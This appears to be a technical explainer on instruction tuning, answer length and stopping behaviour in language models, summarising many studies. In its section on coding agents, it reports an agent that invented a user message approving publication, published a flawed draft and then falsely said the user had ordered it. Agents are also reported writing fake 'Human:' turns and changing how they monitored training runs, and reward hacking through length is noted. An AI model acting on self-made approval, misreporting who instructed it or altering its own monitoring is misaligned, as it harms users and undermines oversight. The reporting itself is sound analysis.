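| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.85 | 12.98 | 16.20 | 14.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.68 | 26.71 | 28.56 | 25.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.60 | 29.60 | 34.51 | 30.65 |

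On average, training on telecoms documents raised the score by 2.8 points, and the much shorter instruction tuning added another 5.8. In five of the six cases, the general instruction-tuned version released by the model's maker also beat the base model trained on telecoms documents. Extra knowledge of the field helped less than learning to answer questions, but the two together worked best.

Training on telecoms documents changed the subject of Gemma 2B's output, but the model was still completing a document. In one of the printed examples, the prompt was only "Radio". The original model continued the word as "Radioactive decay", while the telecoms-trained model continued it as "Radio-frequency identification" and added a definition.

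#### What the comparison leaves open

Some of the gain from instruction tuning may come from generating less text after the answer. A base model could answer correctly and then use the rest of its 100 tokens to invent another question. The paper mentions no stop string, so Mixtral may have judged the invented text along with the answer. Cutting every output after its first answer and judging it again would show how much of the gain comes from better answers.

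The paper also doesn't include a comparison with the original base models tuned on the same 200,000 samples. The makers' versions were tuned on different instruction data and also lacked telecoms training, so we can't attribute their whole deficit to missing telecoms knowledge. Alpaca's responses tend to be short, so they may have suited the 100-token limit better than typical chatbot replies would.

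#### Adding documents to a model that can already answer

Maatouk and colleagues also gave the telecoms documents to two models that were already better at answering questions: Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, and phi-1.5, which learned from exercises and answers during pretraining. When asked for a poem about telecommunications, phi-1.5 wrote one, while the Gemma base model wrote that the poem was about a telephone in a room.

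| Starting model | Original score | After telecoms documents | After documents, then Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, base | 13.59 | 17.07 | 25.31 |
| Phi-1.5 | 14.87 | 13.06 | 18.84 |
| Gemma 2B, Google's tuned version | 19.84 | 18.05 | 24.83 |

Both of these models got worse at telecoms questions after training on telecoms documents, while the ordinary base model improved. The researchers attribute the decline to the documents weakening the models' question-answering behaviour, which training on Alpaca then restored. Phi-2 was also trained on a lot of synthetic textbook material, so further training on specialist documents might cause a similar decline.

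Starting from Google's instruction-tuned version brought no lasting advantage. After continued pretraining on the documents and instruction tuning on Alpaca, the model that started from the tuned version scored half a point below the one that started from the base version. A team that plans a long stage of continued pretraining may as well start from the base model, since it will need instruction tuning afterwards either way.

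Training on a very narrow set of documents can also reduce performance. When Maatouk and colleagues trained Gemma 2B only on the standards, its score on all the telecoms questions fell from 13.59 to 11.18. Even on questions about standards, it scored 9.58, while the version trained on the full collection scored 10.15.

### Mixing general and specialist instructions

Developers can also mix general and specialist instruction pairs in a single stage. To choose the proportions, Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fit a formula to the results of small training runs. For a medical model, it has two parts:

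effective data = M + k × Gᵅ

predicted loss = C × (effective data)^(−β) + E

M is the number of medical tokens and G is the number of general tokens. The constants k and α determine how much the general data count as a substitute for medical data. C and β determine how fast the loss falls as effective data grow, and E is the loss that remains however much data is added. The researchers estimate these constants by varying the amounts of medical and general data, then look for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

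Their medical case study used general pairs from a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, and medical pairs from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. The method recommended 67.7% general data and 32.3% medical data. The researchers compared this mixture with medical data alone, using 10 million tokens each time:

| Training data | Accuracy on PubMedQA | Perplexity (lower is better) |
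|---|---|---|
| 67.7% general, 32.3% medical | 76.8% | 5.42 |
| All medical | 76.4% | 5.48 |

The case study doesn't name its model. The paper's other experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The mixture's lead of 0.4 percentage points equals two questions on PubMedQA's usual 500-question test set, too few to show that general data improved the medical answers. Still, the team replaced two-thirds of the medical data with general data without a visible drop in accuracy, so a hospital with few medical examples could try adding general ones to its training set. However, PubMedQA's answers are only yes, no or maybe, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the model stops after a longer response.

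The exact split is also hard to explain from the published formula. Replacing a medical token with a general one helps only if the general token adds more than one token of effective data. The researchers take α to be between 0 and 1, so each general token adds less than the one before. They also require that the 660,000 general tokens in the small runs count for no more than 660,000 medical tokens. Under these conditions, the best mixture could contain at most about 243,000 general tokens, or 2.4% of the 10 million. The recommended 67.7% probably depends on something the paper doesn't describe. This doesn't affect the measured scores, but other teams shouldn't treat two-thirds as a proven ratio.

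#### The cost of finding a mixture

Training only on specialist pairs takes little compute, but Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Finetune Once* that it can make a model's general abilities collapse. Mixing in general data usually prevents this, although the best ratio varies between fields and takes repeated experiments to find. If a team tries one, two, three, four and five parts of general data for each part of specialist data, its five runs process 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20 times the specialist dataset.

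Their alternative uses the general data only once, to calculate an average gradient, the direction in which those data would move the model's weights. The learning rate is zero at this point, so the weights don't change. Training on the specialist data then combines the two directions:

g = γ × g_general + (1 − γ) × g_specialist

The weight γ falls steadily to zero, so only the specialist data affect training by the end. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this and two other changes to the training procedure improved a combined score for general and specialist performance by an average of 5.8% and cut computing time by 91%. If the general data consist of instruction pairs with end tokens, their gradient should also make the model more likely to stop after an answer, but the combined score doesn't measure that.

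### General and medical instructions for phi-1.5

A thousand general examples can sometimes prepare a small model for medical questions better than a thousand medical ones. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, tuned phi-1.5 on LIMA's general examples or on medical instructions from a collection called MedInstruct. GPT-4 Turbo then rated the models' responses to 216 medical requests from 1 to 5:

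| Training data | Weights trained | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general | LoRA | 4.56 | 4.85 | 4.54 | 3.55 | 3.26 |
| 1,000 medical | LoRA | 4.32 | 4.26 | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.16 |
| 1,000 general | All | 4.35 | 4.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 medical | All | 3.52 | 3.74 | 3.44 | 3.31 | 3.23 |
| 52,000 medical | All | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.30 |

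With LoRA, training on the general examples produced more helpful, clearer and more factual responses, while training on the medical examples produced deeper and more engaging ones. When the researchers trained all the weights, the general examples produced better responses on all five qualities. Phi-1.5 was less helpful and less clear, though slightly more accurate, after training on 52,000 medical examples than after training on LIMA's thousand. The test requests came from the same project as the medical training data, which should have favoured the models tuned on that data.

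The result doesn't hold for larger models. Llama 2 7B, tuned with LoRA, scored 4.54 on helpfulness and 4.63 on factuality after training on a thousand medical examples, compared with 3.84 and 3.95 after training on LIMA's examples. Mistral 7B also did better with the medical data. It isn't clear why phi-1.5 differs.

The choice of general data also matters. When trained with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 general examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, phi-1.5 scored 3.83 for helpfulness. It scored well above that when trained on either LIMA or the thousand medical examples.

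#### Damage to specialist knowledge

Ghosh and colleagues also found that training all the weights can introduce false statements. One such model gave the Cheshire Cat as the smallest dog breed, apparently because its instruction data contained a list of cartoon cats. The version tuned with LoRA correctly gave the Chihuahua. In a medical assistant, such an error could do far more harm than a few lines of extra text.

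This suggests training all the weights on specialist documents and then using LoRA for general instruction tuning. The telecoms models learned too little from specialist documents with LoRA, but in instruction tuning a model would have less to learn, mainly how to begin, organise and end an answer. Maatouk and colleagues didn't try this combination. They trained all the weights in both stages and still improved the telecoms scores, so any damage to those scores was smaller than the benefit.

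### Evidence that base models can do better

Some results seem to suggest that specialist users would do better without instruction tuning. In January 2026, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K and MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. These are the percentages solved by two of the larger models:

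| Test | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Kimi K2, base | Kimi K2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no worked examples | 90.82 | 58.15 | 98.86 | 67.63 |
| GSM8K, eight worked examples | 95.37 | 91.51 | 97.88 | 95.83 |
| MedCalc, no worked examples | 51.67 | 44.89 | 76.22 | 70.11 |

Without worked examples, the base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs on GSM8K and six of the eight on MedCalc. The largest gap on GSM8K was 32.67 points, for Llama 3 70B.

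#### Unequal attempts

A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts gave the right answer, but the base and tuned models' attempts weren't equally varied. For each base model, the researchers started each of the 20 outputs with a different first token and continued by greedy decoding. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, that temperature raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The model then picks the less likely token about once in 3,300 times, so the 20 attempts would often be nearly the same.

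A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each of 20 independent attempts will solve it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If all 20 attempts are identical, the probability stays at 30%. The base models' attempts weren't fully independent and the tuned models' weren't fully identical, but the sampling method clearly favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison using the same sampling method for future work.

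#### How the researchers extracted the answers

Extra text from the base models couldn't lower their scores, because a small helper model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted only the first final answer from each output. It was instructed to ignore any other questions, answers or examples. The paper gives no length limit for the base models' outputs.

The tuned models had to write their reasoning and then their answer in a JSON record, within 8,192 tokens. Software repaired small formatting errors, but an output that hit the limit before the answer field would have had no answer to score. The study therefore tested the tuned models partly on formatting, while the helper model handled formatting for the base models.

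The tuned version of Llama 3 70B solved 58% of the GSM8K problems without worked examples and 92% with eight. It could evidently do most of the mathematics, so much of the gap in the first comparison must come from the prompt and the format.

Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors and need checking. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models, have the same scores in six of the seven categories. All the figures for the Qwen3-0.6B base model with one worked example match those for the Qwen3-8B base model with none.

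The study supports the view that a base model can already have much of the ability a specialist needs. But a hospital can't use 20 answers to a dosage question if it doesn't know which is right. The relevant comparison for a hospital would give each model one attempt, then check both the answer and any text that follows it.

### When task tuning alone is enough

A team can skip general instruction tuning if every request has the same form and the task data contain enough complete responses, each followed by an end token. For example, a model that sorts patient messages into five categories only has to learn to choose one of five answers and then stop.

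Maatouk and colleagues tested this approach on telecoms research papers. In one task, the model had to decide whether one paper cited another. In a second, it had to pick the cited paper from a list of candidates. They tuned Llama base models directly on these and similar tasks, with and without the telecoms documents first, but with no general instruction tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

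| Task | Model | Base | Base, then task tuning | Telecoms documents, then task tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this paper cite that one? | Llama 3.2 1B | 21.34 | 51.26 | 52.61 |
| Does this paper cite that one? | Llama 3 8B | 51.75 | 75.56 | 78.56 |
| Which paper does it cite? | Llama 3.2 1B | 10.04 | 56.10 | 58.29 |
| Which paper does it cite? | Llama 3 8B | 55.67 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

After both stages, Llama 3 8B came close to GPT-4o's score of 79.85% on the yes-or-no task and beat its 64.55% on the other task. The telecoms documents helped a little in every case, but most of the small model's improvement came from task tuning.

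The small model's results on the yes-or-no task also show how learning the answer format can look like a gain in ability. The training data had equal numbers of real and false citations. If the test did too, guessing would score about 50%. The base model's 21% therefore suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The tuned model's 51% suggests that it had learned to answer but not to tell real citations from false ones. On the list task, with one correct paper and ten wrong ones, guessing would score about 9%, so 56% shows that the small model had learned something about the task itself.

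Task tuning alone is risky when users can ask for anything. Training on one task can make a model answer other requests too, but the model may end those answers the way it ended answers in training. The model tuned on GSM8K, for example, put four hash marks and a number after unrelated answers. A hospital assistant tuned only on yes-or-no questions could answer "Yes" and stop when a nurse asks for an explanation.

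A team can check whether it needs general data by tuning two copies of the same base model, one on the task data alone and the other on general instructions and then the task data. It then gives both copies requests like those users will send, with no stop strings and a generous length limit, and counts how many outputs are correct, how many end right after the answer and how many stop too soon. If the two copies do equally well, the general stage isn't needed for that use.

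## Why tuned models can stop and still say too much

A 20-token response and a 600-token response each finish with one end token, so training on either teaches a model to stop. Training on the longer one also teaches it to write 600 tokens first. A tuned model can therefore end nearly every output by itself and still write far more than the user needed, a problem called verbosity that is distinct from generating extra text after the answer.

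Suppose 70% of the responses in a tuning set end with an offer of further help starting with "Let", and the other 30% end right after the answer. Training brings h, the chance of stopping, to 0.30 after the answer. Greedy decoding therefore always picks "Let", and the model writes out the offer before stopping. Every output ends properly, but none stops right after the answer, as 30% of the training responses do.

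### Length in the training responses

Long demonstrations therefore tend to produce long answers, which some developers want. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the thousand longest examples in Alpaca and got detailed responses. But in one run, after an early stage, the responses became shorter with each pass through the data while the win rate kept rising. The researchers conclude that the model was also learning to organise its answers better.

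A model also learns which lengths suit which requests. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the same tuned model on two sets of prompts. Its responses averaged 100 tokens on questions that call for long explanations and 59 on conversations.

### How preference training adds length

After instruction tuning, developers often use preference training. People or other models pick the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

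If the winning responses tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A response that continues past a possible ending has another token where the end token could have been. Rewarding that response makes the other token more likely, which lowers h at that point.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect on Llama models with 7 billion parameters:

| Preference data | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
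|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, questions judged by people | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions ranked by votes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations with machine-made preferences | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers sorted the outputs into groups of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement disappeared. The Stack responses were already close to the length limit, so the model had less room to gain reward by writing more.

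The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the ordinary reward. On each of the other two datasets, the two models' results were within one point of each other. The judges may have favoured longer answers.

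Length alone doesn't explain those wins. When the researchers sampled eight responses at a time from the original model and kept the longest, the chosen responses won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though they were longer on average than those from the model trained on the formula. Training for length must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for moving too far from the original model discouraged repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers.

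Later studies still find that judges favour length. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken responses, using pairs with tied ratings. Every model tended to prefer the longer response. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, though, and the bias didn't change how the judges ranked the systems overall.

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model favoured verbose answers, while newer ones sometimes overcorrected and penalised them. Preference training could therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the reward model. A survey from the same year, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still lists writing style, especially length, as the feature that models most often exploit to raise their reward.

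Overlong answers may also have causes outside the reward model. Young points out on the forum LessWrong that many reasoning models lose access to their private reasoning when the user sends another message. They can then no longer use anything they left out of the visible answer, which might encourage longer answers, though this explanation is untested.

### Are base models the wordy ones?

Cheng and colleagues compared length with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. At each step, entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 give 0.008.

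The entropy rate of an output is its average entropy per token. The length–entropy correlation measures how this rate varies with length across outputs for the same prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive value means that longer outputs tend to be less predictable per token, and a negative value means the opposite.

The table gives this correlation for each task and model. The approximate average lengths are the published total entropy per output divided by the published entropy per token.

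| Task | Model | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned | Average tokens, base | Average tokens, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | −0.02 | 0.09 | 270 | 260 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.27 | 0.38 | 360 | 190 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 3 12B | −0.13 | 0.23 | 320 | 380 |
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | −0.41 | 0.61 | 400 | 390 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38 | 0.26 | 280 | 530 |
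| Programming | Gemma 3 12B | −0.27 | 0.40 | 510 | 410 |
| Sentence completion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.52 | 530 | 220 |
| Sentence completion | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.26 | −0.29 | 510 | 220 |
| Sentence completion | Gemma 3 12B | −0.23 | 0.15 | 500 | 890 |
| Stories | Qwen3-8B | −0.27 | 0.16 | 350 | 550 |
| Stories | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.13 | 660 | 440 |
| Stories | Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.02 | 330 | 1,120 |

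The correlation was higher in the tuned version in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the one decrease was small enough to be due to chance. Longer outputs from the base models were usually more predictable per token, as we would expect if some of their length came from repetition. Longer outputs from the tuned models mostly had an entropy rate as high as that of shorter ones, or higher.

Cheng and colleagues describe tuned outputs as generally longer than base outputs, based on the distribution of lengths. But the average tuned output was clearly longer in five comparisons, clearly shorter in five and about the same in two. Both descriptions can be right, because a few base outputs that run on for thousands of tokens can raise the base average without changing the typical length.

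Base models aren't always wordier than tuned ones. When the prompt contained only a request, some of their outputs ended after a fragment that didn't answer it. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, they often went on to write more questions and answers. Their average length on mathematics rose to between about 1,200 and 1,900 tokens, compared with 125 to 170 for the tuned versions. Much of this was text outside the answer, whereas a tuned model's excess is more often part of the answer itself.

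Entropy doesn't measure usefulness. Nonsense can be very unpredictable, and a tuned model can add a varied list of warnings that nobody needs. The negative correlations for base models also depend partly on counting only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. With 5,000 tokens, the correlation was negative for the base model in 7 of 12 cases instead of 11. The correlation was still higher after tuning in 11 of 12 cases, so the difference between base and tuned models is the more reliable result.

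### Ways to shorten answers

#### Shorter demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to show the model shorter answers. Cheng and colleagues gave tuned models prompts with five examples, and the example answers in the story task were short. The average length of the models' stories fell from about 550 tokens to 120 for Qwen, from 440 to 210 for Llama and from 1,120 to 640 for Gemma. Short responses in the tuning data should also help, since they raise h after a brief answer, but this experiment didn't test that because it changed only the prompt.

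#### Length-controlled evaluation

If judges favour long responses, developers may choose a wordier model because it appears better. A length-controlled win rate corrects for this by estimating how much the difference in length affected the judge's preferences, then removing that effect. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for overlong answers, notes that this correction brought automatic rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses. Singhal and colleagues instead compared responses of similar length, which cut the measured reward gain on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.02.

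Length-controlled evaluation doesn't shorten any answers itself, but it removes one reason to train models that write long ones.

#### Length penalties

Developers can also reduce the reward for long responses during training. Singhal and colleagues tried

new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N is the greatest length they wanted and σ is the typical spread of the rewards. On RLCD, this reduced the average response from 94 tokens to 72. However, simulated judges preferred the result to that of ordinary preference training only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward at all.

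Rescaling the rewards worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128. Judges preferred the shorter responses 49% of the time, so they saw almost no loss in quality. But rescaling was less successful on the other two datasets.

The researchers also tried to fix the reward model by balancing the lengths of winning and losing responses in its training data. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model had apparently relied heavily on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias, such as length, redirects the pressure of training elsewhere.

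#### Instructions to be brief

Users can ask for a short answer. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) interrupted three reasoning models partway through their work with the user message "Resolve this concisely." Average scores over six benchmarks rose for all three, and this wording did better than the others tested. Even an empty user message helped, so some of the benefit came from the interruption itself. These results suggest that asking for brevity needn't lower scores, but they don't show how many tokens it saves.

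Banning particular phrases is riskier. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that banning a single common word or punctuation mark made tuned models' answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive. Base models showed no consistent loss. Banning only a conversational opening such as "Certainly!" made the most sensitive model's answers 40% less comprehensive. A developer who bans pleasantries to save a few tokens could therefore lose much of the answer as well.

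### Writing the user's next message

Tuned models can still continue a conversation past their own turn, as Llama 3 did when the software running it ignored the turn-end token. Newer models also depend on a turn-end token. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 finish with one, while the base versions finish with an end-of-sequence token.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this ability in *Magpie*. They gave tuned Llama 3 models only the opening of a user's turn, with no request in it, and the models wrote plausible requests that finished with an end token. The researchers then put each request into the normal chat template to get a response. They produced 4 million instruction-response pairs this way without writing any starting questions. Over half the requests in one resulting collection were for information, and others were for creative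 writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics.

The method works even when loss masking excludes the instructions from the training objective. Xu and colleagues suspect that models still retain some memory of the instructions in their tuning data. Pretraining probably also contributes, since base models can already write questions.

Tuned models are less reliable at continuing an existing conversation. Xu and colleagues' smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, was especially likely to stop writing as the user when it was supposed to play that role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (*Beyond the Assistant Turn*, 2026) had 11 newer models each answer a question and then write the user's next message. On school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, most models almost never wrote a genuine reaction to the answer. Many of the failures repeated the original question, much as a base model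 adds another exercise.

Qwen3.5-27B wrote a genuine follow-up on the mathematics problems 22% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, up from 0% with greedy decoding. Cutting off the end of the answer also made genuine follow-ups more common. In one example, the model then wrote "Complete your answer." as the user's message.

*AuditBench* (2026) looks for hidden behaviours in models by having them write the user's messages. Its instructions describe a model as "somewhat competent at pretending to be the user", and say that the invented messages sometimes mention topics related to the hidden behaviour.

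#### Invented messages in coding agents

The turn-end token normally keeps users from seeing these continuations, but several users reported failures in 2026. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to find the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found them, then generated a message to itself saying that they were all intentional and that it should deploy the article. It published the draft with the errors, and when Dwyer questioned this, it insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction.

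Young and a colleague saw similar behaviour in Claude Code while it was monitoring training runs on its own. Between checks, it wrote messages beginning with "Human:" and acted on them, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported the problem in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026). After the agent offered several options, a message choosing option B appeared, with a date and time. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if they had.

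The cause isn't clear from these reports. In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer first blamed the software around the model for mislabelling messages, then added that people had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces. The Cursor user's account also showed requests to Claude Opus 4.7, so a fault only in Claude Code's software wouldn't explain every case.

The model may be writing "Human:" as ordinary text where it should produce the turn-end token. The software would then keep generating text, and the invented message would become part of what the model continues. The raw tokens would show whether this happened.

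An invented user message wastes some tokens in a chatbot, but an agent can treat it as approval to publish a draft or delete a file. Software can reduce this risk by accepting approval only through the user's own input.

### Reasoning models that loop

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They learned to stop after the answer, so they can fail to stop when they never reach it. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts an output as a persistent loop only if it keeps repeating itself and runs to the length limit, so an output that repeats an equation and then finishes normally doesn't count.

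Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, while several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely did.

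OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The smaller model looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% of the time on easy ones. In one case, QwQ-32B was given the smaller model's text from just before a loop, and it continued to make progress on the problem without getting stuck.

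Pipis and colleagues attribute this looping partly to how a smaller model learns difficult steps from a larger one. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier point 30%. If the smaller model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it divides the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Returning to the earlier point still has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding picks it every time, and each repetition makes another more likely.

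Raising the temperature mostly removed the loops, which is why many developers recommend it. But the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B, because sampling doesn't teach a model which step is correct. *Circular Reasoning* proposes using the network's internal states to predict some loops before they form, which could let software intervene instead of waiting for the length limit.
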